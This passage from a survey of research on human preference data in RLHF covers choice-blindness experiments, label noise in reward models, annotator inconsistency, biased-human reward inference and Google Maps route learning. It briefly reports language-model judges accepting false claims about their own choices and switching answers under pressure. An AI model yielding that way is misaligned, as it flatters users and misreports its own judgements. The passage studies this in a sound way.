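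One participant had chosen an answer explaining that Lucifer is called the morning star because of the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised that answer as specific and accurate.

Such cases were a minority, though. Wu had language models sort the 200 explanations by the answer each referred to, then checked the results.

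| What the explanation referred to | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| The swap itself | 9% |
| The answer the person had really chosen | 34.5% |
| The answer shown in its place | 21% |
| Nothing specific, such as "Good response. I like it" | 35.5% |

In over a third of cases, people defended their real choice while looking at the wrong answer. They may have been writing from memory without rereading the page. Nine of the people who reported no swap during the task described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. The 91% figure measures how often people did not report a swap during the task, and it overstates how often they lost track of what they preferred.

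The rate of missed swaps also isn't an error rate for RLHF labels, because the computer recorded each choice before the swap and real annotation systems don't switch the answers. Finding out how many labels are unstable would require showing people the same pair again to see if they chose the same answer, which Wu leaves to future work. The experiment does suggest that many of these choices were weakly held. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. People might miss fewer swaps if they cared more about the result.

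Using AI judges instead of people doesn't clearly solve the problem. Wu told 15 language models that they had preferred the answer they had just rejected. Nine of them almost always corrected the claim, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. But some of the nine seemed only to check the claim against the reasons they had written down. DeepSeek-R1 accepted it 1.5% of the time when its reasons were still in view and 52% when it had given a choice without reasons. When the experimenter named the model's real choice and then urged it to reconsider, the median model changed its choice 91% of the time. All of these models are older than the best ones of late 2026, which may be harder to sway.

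### What unreliable labels do to a reward model

Wu also tested the effect of wrong labels by training reward models on about 160,000 comparisons from the same dataset after reversing a random share of them. In a small model with 86 million parameters, reversing 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. In a model with 2 billion parameters, halving the gap took 33%. Accuracy, meaning how often the model scores the preferred answer higher, fell much more slowly, so a developer who watched only accuracy would hardly notice the effect of the wrong labels. In the small model, accuracy dropped by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30%.

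The softmax rule explains why the two measures diverge. If 95% of annotators prefer an answer, reversing 16% of the labels at random reduces that share to about 81%. The better answer still ranks first, but the inferred utility gap falls from 2.9 to 1.4. In the data, random reversals therefore resemble a lower β. High accuracy is partly reassuring, because the reward model still puts most answers in the right order. But the smaller gap matters in the last stage of RLHF, where the score is weighed against the penalty that keeps the language model close to its earlier version.

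The effect of wrong labels also depends on which ones are wrong. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the widest gap in scores, most of the signal remained, but reversing the 30% with the narrowest gap nearly destroyed it. If people change their answers most often on close calls, their errors will fall where they do the most damage. This is plausible, but the study's evidence for it comes from the AI judges, because the human participants never said how strongly they preferred an answer.

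In a final test, each reward model picked the best of up to 64 answers to a prompt, and a reward model trained on the original labels scored the picks. With half the labels reversed, the picks were inevitably no better than random, because the labels themselves were random. More worryingly, that model's own scores for its picks kept rising as it got more answers to choose from, so they didn't reveal the failure.

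### Rating the same answer again

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), unlike Wu, looked for repeated questions in existing data. They argue that developers should check whether annotators' responses are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them, and they distinguish four kinds of response. Genuine preferences are stable, though some are still unsettled. Constructed preferences depend on what comes to mind and carry partial information, while non-attitudes carry none. Measurement artefacts arise when the task fails, for instance when someone misreads the scale.

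They used two datasets. The first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), contains 68,371 chatbot answers that 1,500 people rated during their own conversations with language models. People moved a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that they couldn't see. In the second, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful 150 requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100.

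Ghafouri and colleagues searched for similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (20%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). When they calculated a rate for each person, the typical PRISM participant was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs, and the typical PluriHarms participant on 37%.

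These rates overstate how often preferences are unstable. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs involved the same answer word for word. In the rest, people gave different scores to different answers, which need not mean their preferences were unstable. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues thought the requests in four of the seven pairs differed in harmfulness. The three pairs they considered equivalent are a better guide. On those, 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30, which is still a lot of variation on a 100-point scale.

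The strictest test in PRISM used the 44 cases in which one person scored the same answer from the same model twice and the scores were at least 15 points apart. The average difference was 35 points. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases into their four kinds.

| Kind of response | Cases | Example | One person's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
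| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that only repeats the user's words | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

Ghafouri and colleagues selected only 44 cases from a dataset of 68,371 ratings, and chose them for being inconsistent, so the cases can't show how common non-attitudes are. Sorting them also required judgement. For example, the researchers asked whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, and decided that nobody could about a greeting. They then classified all 18 cases with greetings, thanks and similar content as non-attitudes. The researchers take this pattern as a sign that their categories are meaningful, but their sorting method would have produced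 much of it anyway.

There are other explanations for some of the scores. Someone might give "Hi there!" a 10 because the conversation before it had gone badly. Some of the repeats may also have been rated on the same occasion. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), a later study using the same data, participants rated two answers from one model at each turn after the first. A model can easily produce the same greeting twice, and a person who sees two identical answers with two sliders may feel that they are supposed to score them differently.

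In the most striking example from PluriHarms, two requests asked for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One mentioned ignoring alarms, and the other mentioned suppressing automatic shutdown to maximise power. One person rated them 100 and 0, and 24% of the people who rated both gave scores more than 30 points apart. A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent. Someone could reasonably disagree about this pair, since maximising power at least sounds like a purpose an engineer might have, but a gap of 100 points is much harder to defend.

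### Removing the inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistency affects the verdicts a developer would use. They grouped the PluriHarms requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied within random sets of that person's ratings. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the other half. They report that removing the inconsistent raters in a simulation with panels of five reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests.

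That percentage is difficult to match with the detailed results. When only the more consistent raters remain, the verdict changes on 17 of the 150 requests (11%). When only the *less* consistent raters remain, it changes on another 11. The two sets together make up roughly 18.6% of the requests, but dividing the 17 by a smaller number of requests could also give that figure. The dataset was also deliberately weighted towards borderline requests, on which a small panel's verdict changes easily, so the share of changed verdicts would probably be lower in ordinary data.

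A more serious problem is that the measure may not identify unreliable people. Li and colleagues built their dataset by writing milder and more harmful versions of many requests, so requests on the same theme should often get different ratings. Someone who rates every request about self-harm a 90 will look more consistent than someone who carefully separates requests for safety advice from requests for methods, yet removing the second person would make the labels worse. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering by this measure improves a reward model. They also found that age, education, politics and personality predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't avoid it by recruiting people with particular traits of this kind.

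### Why averaging removes some errors and leaves others

Developers usually hope that errors will cancel out when enough people answer. This happens if each person's error is independent and as likely to be too high as too low. If such errors typically move a rating by 20 points, the average of 100 people's ratings will typically be off by 2 points and the average of 10,000 by 0.2, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of people. But if a phrase in the question raises everyone's rating by 15 points, the average will be 15 points too high however many people answer.

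Both kinds of error appear in the PluriHarms data. Two requests about finding weaknesses in software had much the same content, yet 22% of people rated them more than 30 points apart. These differences went in both directions, and the average ratings were almost equal, at 48 and 49. Individuals were about equally inconsistent on the reactor requests, but the average ratings for those were 80 and 65. If the two reactor requests are equivalent, a reward model trained on these ratings would learn to treat one phrasing as more dangerous, however many people rated them.

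Averaging over several wordings would reduce the effect of any one of them, but it wouldn't necessarily reveal what people think. A poll that used both versions of the disease problem equally often would find 47% in favour of the certain programme, and that number depends on the mix of wordings as much as on the public. If people construct a preference when they are asked for it, there may be no neutral wording to correct towards.

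The conditions in which annotators work could cause a similar shared error. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who spend long hours reading distressing material may come to favour answers that offer immediate emotional comfort. If a fraction f of judgements is made under strain, and strain raises the chance of preferring the comforting answer by d, the overall preference becomes

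p = p₀ + f × d,

where p₀ is the preference without strain. The number of annotators doesn't appear in the formula. If calm annotators would split evenly, and strain adds 15 percentage points to a fifth of the judgements, the comforting answer wins 53% of the time with a thousand judgements or a million. The Bradley–Terry model turns this into an advantage of 0.12 in reward, which later training can amplify.

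This is so far only a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no data on whether annotators' preferences shift in this way, and their calculations use illustrative numbers. Most of the evidence they cite of strain comes from content moderators, who do related but different work. They propose an audit of chatbots' emotional style, with a pilot on three publicly available versions of one model. The pilot would test whether their measures work, but it couldn't trace a chatbot's style back to the people who trained it. Researchers would need companies' records of what each annotator had read and when, or an experiment that varied the working conditions, to do that.

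### Inattention, noise and easy cases

Some annotators in these studies were surely not paying attention. A person who gives 47 points to a reply that only repeats the question probably hasn't read it, and some of the scores for "Hello" may be careless movements of a slider. But Ghafouri and colleagues report that people who pass attention checks are still inconsistent, and that these inconsistencies vary with the wording and type of content. For a reward model, the cause of the errors matters less than whether they tend in one direction. Careless errors that go both ways will mostly cancel, but skimming could make people rely more on an alarming word or on the length of an answer, and the resulting errors won't cancel.

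Statisticians have a stronger reply. A better model of noise could account for the problem, perhaps by estimating a separate reliability for each annotator and a separate difficulty for each item. Ghafouri and colleagues object that an uninformative response needs different treatment from one that is informative under a particular wording. A rich enough model could represent that difference too, but it can't estimate the effect of wording from data in which every item has only one wording. If only one of the reactor requests had been rated, no model could separate the 15 points due to the phrase from the harm of the request itself. Methods that give biased labels less weight have the same limit. The remedy is to collect ratings of repeated and reworded items, after which ordinary statistics may be enough.

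Many judgements are stable. 89% of people rated two harmless questions about the education of executives at Goldman Sachs within 15 points of each other. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that annotators probably have firm preferences when one answer is clearly better, and such comparisons make up a good deal of RLHF. This is less reassuring for the newest models, because as chatbots improve, more of the comparisons are between two good answers. Wu found that reversing the labels on such close comparisons did the most damage.

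### Treating feedback as a survey

Survey researchers have dealt with these problems for decades. They pretest their questions, vary the wording and order, and sometimes offer "don't know" as an answer, which can change the results considerably. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue that RLHF is partly a survey because it selects people, asks them questions and combines their answers. They find that it falls short of the standards of survey research, for example in defining whom the annotators represent and in checking that the questions measure what they are meant to. They rely on a critical reading of OpenAI's public documents since 2017, so their findings concern what one company has disclosed and don't measure errors in the labels.

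They also compare RLHF to content moderation, because it directly decides which kinds of output a chatbot may produce. They note that developers tell annotators in advance what counts as a good answer. Such instructions can make ratings more consistent without making them more representative of what people want. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) studies whether developers can deliberately lead people to express preferences in a way that fits the model of choice the algorithm assumes. This could make rewards easier to infer when people already have a goal in mind and need help expressing it. When people form a preference only as they are asked for it, the same influence might supply the preference.

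Whether that is a problem depends on the annotators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles: extending the developer's own judgement, giving evidence about some question, and having authority to decide. An annotator who applies a company's definition of harm needs to apply it reliably but doesn't need a personal view. But if the company says that its chatbot reflects what the public wants, answers that came from the instructions don't support that claim.

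Consistency checks also miss some disagreements about meaning. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each could repeat their own ratings exactly, and a reward model would still average answers to two different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators about how they understand the criteria, or testing statistically whether an item works differently in different groups.

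Checking whether annotators' answers are stable takes fairly little extra work. One proposal is to repeat 5 to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 others in between so that people don't just remember their earlier answer. This would add an estimated 5 to 10% to the work. Most widely used RLHF datasets contain no such repeats, so their users can't tell how many labels would stay the same if the annotators were asked again.

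## Tests of algorithms that allow for human error

Asking annotators the same question again shows whether their answers are stable, but not whether an algorithm has inferred the right preferences from those answers. To check that, researchers would need to know the right preferences already, and they don't know them for real people. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) add in *Human irrationality* that experimenters can't assign biases to people, and that each person has a mixture of biases, some still undiscovered.

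Most researchers test these algorithms on simulated people. They write a program with a known reward function and a known bias, record what it does, and give the algorithm only that record. The gap between the inferred reward function and the true one measures the algorithm's error. A few experimenters instead recruit real people and give them a goal, such as earning as much as possible in a game. Simulated people make only the errors the researcher thought of, while real people playing for points may err differently than they do in everyday choices.

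### Inferring preferences, beliefs and temptation together

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman present an algorithm that compares several explanations of a person's behaviour. Each explanation specifies what the person likes, what she believes, how she discounts the future and how noisy her choices are. The algorithm calculates how likely she would be to act as she did under each explanation, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each explanation is.

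The simulated people discount hyperbolically, which produces the same changes of mind as the present-bias factor b. A utility of u that is d steps away counts as

u / (1 + k × d),

where a larger k means more impatience. In an invented version of the paper's main example, a woman with k = 1 is walking to lunch. A doughnut is worth 6 to her and a meal at a vegetarian cafe 12. The nearest doughnut shop is 3 steps away and the cafe is 6. When she sets out, the doughnut counts as 6/4 = 1.5 and the cafe as 12/7 = 1.7, so she heads for the cafe. Two steps before it she passes another branch of the doughnut shop. At the door the doughnut counts as 6 and the cafe as only 12/3 = 4, and she goes in.

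An algorithm that assumes consistent planning has to treat this route as a slip, because she would have gone to the nearer shop if she had wanted a doughnut and kept walking if she had wanted the cafe. Evans and colleagues' algorithm can explain the route as the result of a temptation she didn't foresee. With the other numbers fixed, this explanation works only if the cafe is worth between 10.5 and 18 to her. If it were worth less, she would have gone to the nearer doughnut shop, and if it were worth more, she would have walked past the second one. So the algorithm infers that she prefers the cafe, although she ate a doughnut.

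Someone who foresees the temptation may take a longer route that avoids the second shop. If that route also passes a noodle shop that is closed, she may instead have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. The algorithm allows for both explanations.

In one test, the algorithm was given three trips by the same simulated person, who ate doughnuts on two of them and took the longer route to the cafe on the third. It assigned a 59% probability to her preferring the cafe. A version that did not allow for time inconsistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the cafe trip as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% thought she preferred the cafe. In another test, people wrote their own explanations of a single trip. The three kinds of explanation that scored highest were the same for people and the algorithm, and mistaken beliefs came up more often than temptation.

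The 54% has a margin of error of 7 points, so the judges may have been evenly split. Their agreement with the algorithm also shows only that its reasoning is familiar, not that it is right. Evans and colleagues wanted a better standard than human judgement. Later researchers mostly measured how close the inferred rewards came to the true ones.

### Altering the planning equation

Chan and colleagues looked for a systematic way to generate biases. They started from the Bellman equation, which defines how well a perfect planner can do from a given situation:

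V(now) = the highest value, over all actions, of Σ P(next) × [r + γ × V(next)].

Here r is the immediate reward, γ is the discount factor, and P(next) is the probability that the action leads to a given next situation. The sum is over all possible next situations. Changing one part of the equation at a time produces models of people who err in different ways.

| Part of the equation | Change | Resulting person |
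|---|---|---|
| Choosing the highest value | Softmax choice | Makes random errors |
| Chances of each outcome | Inflate the likeliest outcomes, or the best ones | Overestimates her control, or is an optimist |
| Reward | Shrink large amounts and give losses extra weight | Is loss-averse and insensitive to scale |
| Adding rewards over time | Count mainly the largest | Neglects how long an experience lasts |
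| Discounting | Discount more steeply, or stop looking after a few steps | Is short-sighted |

Chan and colleagues found that when a machine assumed the softmax rule but the person had some other bias, its inferences were often worse than none. Suppose a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because she hasn't looked far enough ahead to notice a larger one. The machine infers that the small reward must be nearly as good as the large one. The study penalized each inference by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the true reward function. With 64 equally likely candidates, a machine that infers nothing has a penalty of 4.2, while one misled into giving the true function a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a penalty of 6.9.

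The second finding was more surprising. When the machine had an exact model of a person's bias, it often learned more from that person than from a perfectly rational one. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned 7 steps ahead merged between two cars however much he cared about speed, so his behaviour gave almost no evidence about which of four reward functions he had. A driver who planned only 3 steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if he cared a lot about speed, and merged otherwise. Watching this driver raised the probability that the machine gave to the true reward function from 25% to about 50%.

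The same thing happens with the softmax rule. A perfectly reliable person who likes A better than B picks A every time, whether the gap in utility is 0.1 or 10. If she makes softmax errors with a known β, the machine can infer the size of the gap from how often she errs. Chan and colleagues prove that in some cases rational choices reveal nothing about the reward function, while softmax choices reveal it completely.

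This is encouraging only if a machine can find out how a person errs. In small random environments, every kind of bias except loss aversion was, at some strength, more informative than rationality. But the comparison gave the machine the exact type and strength of the bias, which it would never have with a real user. Even with the strength wrong, though, a machine that knew the type often did much better than one that assumed the softmax rule. A machine that mistook one form of short-sightedness for another also did better than one that assumed random error.

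### How exact the model has to be

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how quickly the inferred reward gets worse as the model of the person gets worse. They first proved that in tasks with continuous actions, such as steering, the inferred reward can be badly wrong however close the assumed model is to the person's real behaviour, with an error of more than half the largest possible squared error. They proved this by changing the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data, but there is no reason to expect real biases to follow that pattern.

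They then proved a more hopeful result under an extra assumption. Roughly, raising the reward for chocolate must never make someone switch from chocolate to vanilla, and the probabilities of her choices must respond to rewards strongly enough. In that case

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the model of the person.

The model error is a standard measure of how far the model's predicted choice probabilities are from the real ones, and c measures how strongly choices respond to rewards. With c = 1 and a model error of 0.02, the typical error in the reward is at most 0.2. Because the bound is on the squared error, halving this limit to 0.1 requires cutting the model error to a quarter, or 0.005.

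The guarantee is weak when c is small. The woman who presses the wrong button once in a thousand times has a utility 20 higher for the safe option than for the disaster. The softmax rule with β = 1 is off by only about 0.012 on this measure of model error, yet a machine that uses it infers a utility gap of 6.9. At a gap of 20, a softmax chooser almost never picks the disaster, and making the disaster a little better or worse barely changes that probability. So c is at most about two billionths, and the guarantee allows practically any error. It is therefore least useful for outcomes that people nearly always avoid, which include some of the most important ones.

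In simulations, Hong and colleagues found that the reward error shrank steadily as the model of human behaviour improved. They also recruited ten people to play a game of landing a spacecraft, and the players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players, then gave the inference algorithm a series of models ranging from near-perfect play to the imitation. The closer the model was to the players, the better the algorithm inferred where they were trying to land. The researchers saw no sign of a small modelling error causing a large reward error, though the landing spot is a single number and a person's preferences are far more complicated.

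### Learning the errors from data

Developers could also try to learn how people err instead of choosing a bias from a list. A student might start a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and still miss the deadline after several sleepless nights. An assistant that attributes this to impatience might conclude that she enjoys writing at night. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) joke that it could then delete her draft so that she can enjoy writing it again.

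One study used a neural network to represent the planner, the process that turns a person's reward function into behaviour. Any reward function can fit any behaviour if the planner is unrestricted, so the researchers had to add information or assumptions. In one version, they first trained the network on tasks with known rewards. In the other, they started with a network that planned almost rationally and then adjusted it to fit the data. They tested the method on simulated people moving around small grids, and measured what share of the possible reward a robot would earn by acting on the inferred reward function.

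| Method | Share of possible reward, average over 12 kinds of person |
|---|---|
| Assume perfect rationality | 67.0% |
| Assume the softmax rule | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn the planner, starting from near-rationality | 86.4% |
| Learn the planner with no starting assumption | 2.6% |

The result in the last row is what we would expect from the impossibility theorem. The version in that row learned almost nothing about what people wanted, but in the results the paper lists for individual kinds of people, it was the best at predicting what they would do next. A developer who judged the methods by their predictions would therefore have chosen it. For the rational person, it predicted 72.4% of actions correctly, compared with 62.0% for the version that had seen known rewards.

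A drawback of learning the planner was that the network could only approximate good planning. For a rational person, it recovered 86.9% of the possible reward after training on known rewards, while an exact planning calculation recovered 98.1%. The exact calculation also did well for people with some biases, such as those who gave in to temptation (96.1%), even though it modeled them as rational. But it recovered only 8.7% for people who made softmax errors. Shah and colleagues concluded that machines would need a mixture of learning and built-in knowledge of human biases, at least until networks got better at planning.

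In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without a planner. The training data were tasks with known rewards, each paired with examples of how someone behaved. On Shah and colleagues' grids, the method recovered nearly all the possible reward for every kind of simulated person, and matched or beat the version that learned a planner from known rewards.

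The method also worked when the demonstrations weren't attempts at the task. In one simulation, a robot arm had to pick up an object and move it to a target, but the demonstrations only reached towards the target, like someone pointing. The robot trained with this method scored 0.82 on a scale where 1 means reaching the goal and 0 means getting no closer. A robot trained with the true rewards scored 0.90, and ordinary imitation scored zero or less. Demonstrations that always missed in the same way were easier to learn from than noisy ones, because the network could learn to correct a consistent error. That agrees with what Chan and colleagues found for known biases.

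Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, no method can do better on average than theirs with the same behaviour. The proof requires people to behave the same way when the method is used as they did in training. It also requires known rewards, which the simulator supplied in large quantities in the experiments. The main experiments used 1,280 tasks with 10,000 scored situations each. When the researchers cut this to 80 tasks with 100 situations each, the score on a harder version of the object task fell from 0.78 to 0.02.

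With people, the known rewards would have to come from tasks in which someone else sets the goal, such as games or paid work. A machine could learn from such tasks how a person misjudges gravity. It is much less clear that it could learn how the man with the dessert misjudges his evenings, because nobody can assign him a true value for dessert and observe how he acts on it.

### What people compare when they judge behaviour

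The methods so far learn from what people do. When people instead judge a machine's behaviour, the developer has to assume something about what they are comparing. In the training of robots and game-playing programs, annotators often watch two short clips and pick the better one. The usual assumption is that they add up the rewards in each clip, which researchers call its partial return, and apply the softmax rule to the totals. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge the quality of the decisions instead. Their measure is regret:

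regret = value at the start − (rewards in the clip + value at the end),

where each value assumes the best possible play from then on. This version applies when actions have certain outcomes.

Suppose one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall and ends just before the crash, while another shows a car that was about to crash but escapes with a scrape. The penalty is 100 for a crash and 5 for a scrape. The first clip contains no penalty yet, so its partial return is 0, against −5 for the second, and the usual model predicts that people will prefer the first. But the first driver started in a position worth 0 and ended in one worth −100, so his regret is 100. The second driver did as well as he could, so his regret is 0. Most people would surely prefer the second clip.

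Partial return also leaves out information that a machine needs. Suppose a delivery van receives a reward of −1 for each step, and the task ends when it arrives. If a developer adds 2 to the reward for every step, the totals for two clips of equal length rise by the same amount, so the predicted preferences don't change. But the van now receives 1 per step, so it maximises its reward by never arriving. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret would always reveal which behaviour is best, and that comparisons based on partial return sometimes wouldn't.

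The researchers tested both models on 1,812 comparisons by 50 people, who had first learned the rules and payoffs of a delivery game. The regret model fitted people's choices better, with an average penalty of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the partial-return model and 0.69 for guessing. Neither model predicted single comparisons well, since on average they gave people's actual choices probabilities of about 57% and 54% respectively. Both led to near-optimal driving when the machine had about 180 comparisons or more, but with fewer, the regret model succeeded more often. The dataset included a second batch of comparisons that the researchers had collected to help the partial-return model, which did worse than random driving without it.

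If people don't fit the assumed model, a developer can change the model or try to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried the second approach with the same kind of game. They showed some people the regret or partial return of each clip, taught others to calculate it, and gave a third group a reworded question. Showing or teaching either measure made people's answers fit the matching model better, while rewording the question did so only in some cases.

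Making people's answers fit the algorithm's model better didn't always improve the result. The machine more often learned near-optimal driving from people trained to judge by regret, but it learned to drive comparatively poorly from people trained to judge by partial return. The regret training also didn't carry over to a new game, perhaps because learning both the method and the game was tiring. The researchers had told everyone what to want, so the results don't show how such training would affect people who are still forming a preference.

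Most chatbot training compares single answers, and for these the two models are largely the same. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect the choice between the two models to matter more for language models that carry out long tasks.

On long tasks, an annotator's judgement may also depend on what she thinks the machine can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short route along a cliff or a long one inland. An annotator who believes that the car will drive perfectly prefers the cliff road. If the trained car isn't that good, her honest answer makes it more likely to drive off the cliff. If a risky move leads to a win worth 1 or a loss worth −1, and a safe move is worth 0, the risky move is better only if the machine will go on to win more than half the time. Two annotators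 with the same preferences can therefore give opposite answers because they disagree about how well the machine will perform.

Dandekar and colleagues replace the perfect play in the regret formula with the play that the annotator expects. In an experiment, changing what participants believed about a machine's abilities also changed their preferences. In simulations, the machine often ended up worse when annotators assumed that it would play perfectly. It usually does best when annotators' beliefs are close to what it will be able to do after training. Nobody knows that in advance, but a developer could at least tell annotators how often the current version fails.

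### Training chatbots on biased judgements

In 2024, Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues applied prospect theory to chatbot training with a method called Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO). KTO needs only a label of good or bad for each answer, whereas most methods need a comparison of two answers. It measures how much more likely training has made an answer and compares this with a reference point that reflects the average change. Moving a good answer above the reference point, or a bad one below it, counts as a gain, and each further move in that direction adds less. KTO matched or outperformed methods that use pairs of answers in models with 1 to 30 billion parameters.

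KTO also has separate weights for good and bad answers, which can represent loss aversion. The two weights are equal by default, and developers can adjust them when one kind of mark far outnumbers the other. The method's success is therefore weak evidence that annotators are loss-averse. KTO trains the chatbot to produce answers that a person with this value curve would appreciate, and is not designed to remove anyone's bias.

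Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, do try to remove bias, by giving each label its own β. They used test questions designed to bring out known biases. In a classic example, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller, which cannot be correct because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. For each question, the researchers paired the right answer with the answer that the bias would produce. They then simulated the annotators' labels, marking the biased answer as the preferred one in three-quarters of them.

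Next, a language model acting as judge estimated the probability D that the preferred answer reflected a bias. The formula

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × [t − D]))

turns this into a β between 0 and 1, where t is the level of suspicion at which β reaches one half and k sets how sharply it falls. With k = 10 and t = 0.5, a label with D = 0.9 gets a β of 0.02 and one with D = 0.1 gets 0.98. At the start of training, the pull of each label on the reward model is proportional to its β. Three suspect labels together pull with a strength of 0.05, and the one good label pulls the other way with 0.98.

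Finally, the researchers trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a chatbot. On 2,900 new questions, the chatbot gave the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for the same model without this training and about 2% for versions trained with a fixed β. Every fixed value from 0.1 to 1 failed, because changing β for all labels together doesn't change which answer the majority prefers. The benefit remained with other mixtures of labels.

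| Biased labels for each correct one | Right answers with β fixed at 1 | Right answers with β adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The method's success depends heavily on how well the judge recognises bias. For the 21 types of bias that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, the share of right answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four types on which it did little better than guessing, the gain was at most 1 point. A weak judge isn't enough because the biased labels outnumber the correct one. If D is 0.6 for the biased labels and 0.4 for the correct one, the three biased labels count for 0.81 in total and the correct one for 0.73, so the biased answer still wins. The researchers also used 20 examples of each type of bias, with known answers, to find the types on which the judge was usually wrong,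 and reversed its verdicts on those types.

These results show that a chatbot can learn from mostly bad labels if something can identify the bad ones. But the researchers constructed the biased labels without human annotators, and every question had a right answer that the judge could work out. Questions of value often have no such answer. If an annotator prefers the more cautious of two pieces of financial advice, a judge may attribute the choice to loss aversion, but the annotator may simply mind losing money. Lowering β would then discard her preference as an error.

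Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret people's answers only where many experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This is a good defence for factual mistakes such as the gambler's fallacy, but a much weaker one for choices that people often stand by, such as those that break the independence rule.

### Whether language models expect people to be rational

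A language model's judgments and interpretations of human choices should be based on a realistic account of how people choose. In 2024 Ryan Liu, Thomas Griffiths and colleagues asked several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, to predict people's choices between gambles. The models predicted the gamble with the higher average payoff more often than people chose it. A model with this tendency would wrongly predict that the woman would accept a bet with an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100.

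Liu and colleagues also compared how people and models infer preferences from someone else's choices. The inferences agreed closely, because people also tend to assume that others choose rationally. A chatbot can therefore interpret a user's behaviour much as a friend would, and be wrong for the same reason. This is another problem with using human judges as the standard for an algorithm, as Evans and colleagues did.

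The models in that study are now old, and newer ones may have improved. Binz and colleagues found that assistant training makes language models worse at predicting human behaviour, which is one reason to doubt this. But predictions can get worse without overestimating how rational people are, so the finding doesn't settle the question. Researchers could settle it fairly easily by giving current models the same gambles, since the human choices are already on record.

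## Clicks, ratings and satisfaction in deployed systems

Unlike researchers who test an algorithm on simulated people, companies with millions of real users don't know what those users want. Most companies infer this from what users do and design the product accordingly. How well this works depends heavily on the product.

### Routes in Google Maps

The route-preference model in Google Maps is the clearest success. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) fitted a reward function to 110 million trips by people using the app's navigation, after removing trips with loops or poor GPS signals. It then tested the function on trips from other dates, counting a recommendation as correct only if it matched the driver's route exactly.

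The comparison method picked the fastest route after adding hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. It exactly matched the route taken on 42.8% of car trips worldwide, and the new model matched 49.6%, a relative gain of 16%. For mopeds and scooters, which the engineers could test only in a smaller region, the relative gain was 24%. The average overlap between recommended and actual car routes rose less, from 69% to 72%, so many of the new exact matches had probably been near misses before.

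Route choice suits the method unusually well. The driver tells the app where she is going, so her main goal is known. Temptation rarely leads drivers to choose a slow route, and a driver who picks a bad road usually finds out within minutes. The ambiguity from reward shaping also does little harm, because the roads lead to the same places for the drivers who receive the recommendations as for those who supplied the data.

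Even so, some of the learned rewards aren't preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, and the model gave it a large positive reward, which cancelled the map's penalty. If Google corrected the map but kept the reward, the app would send people down that road too often. The drivers were also using Google's navigation on these trips, so many were presumably following a route the app had suggested.

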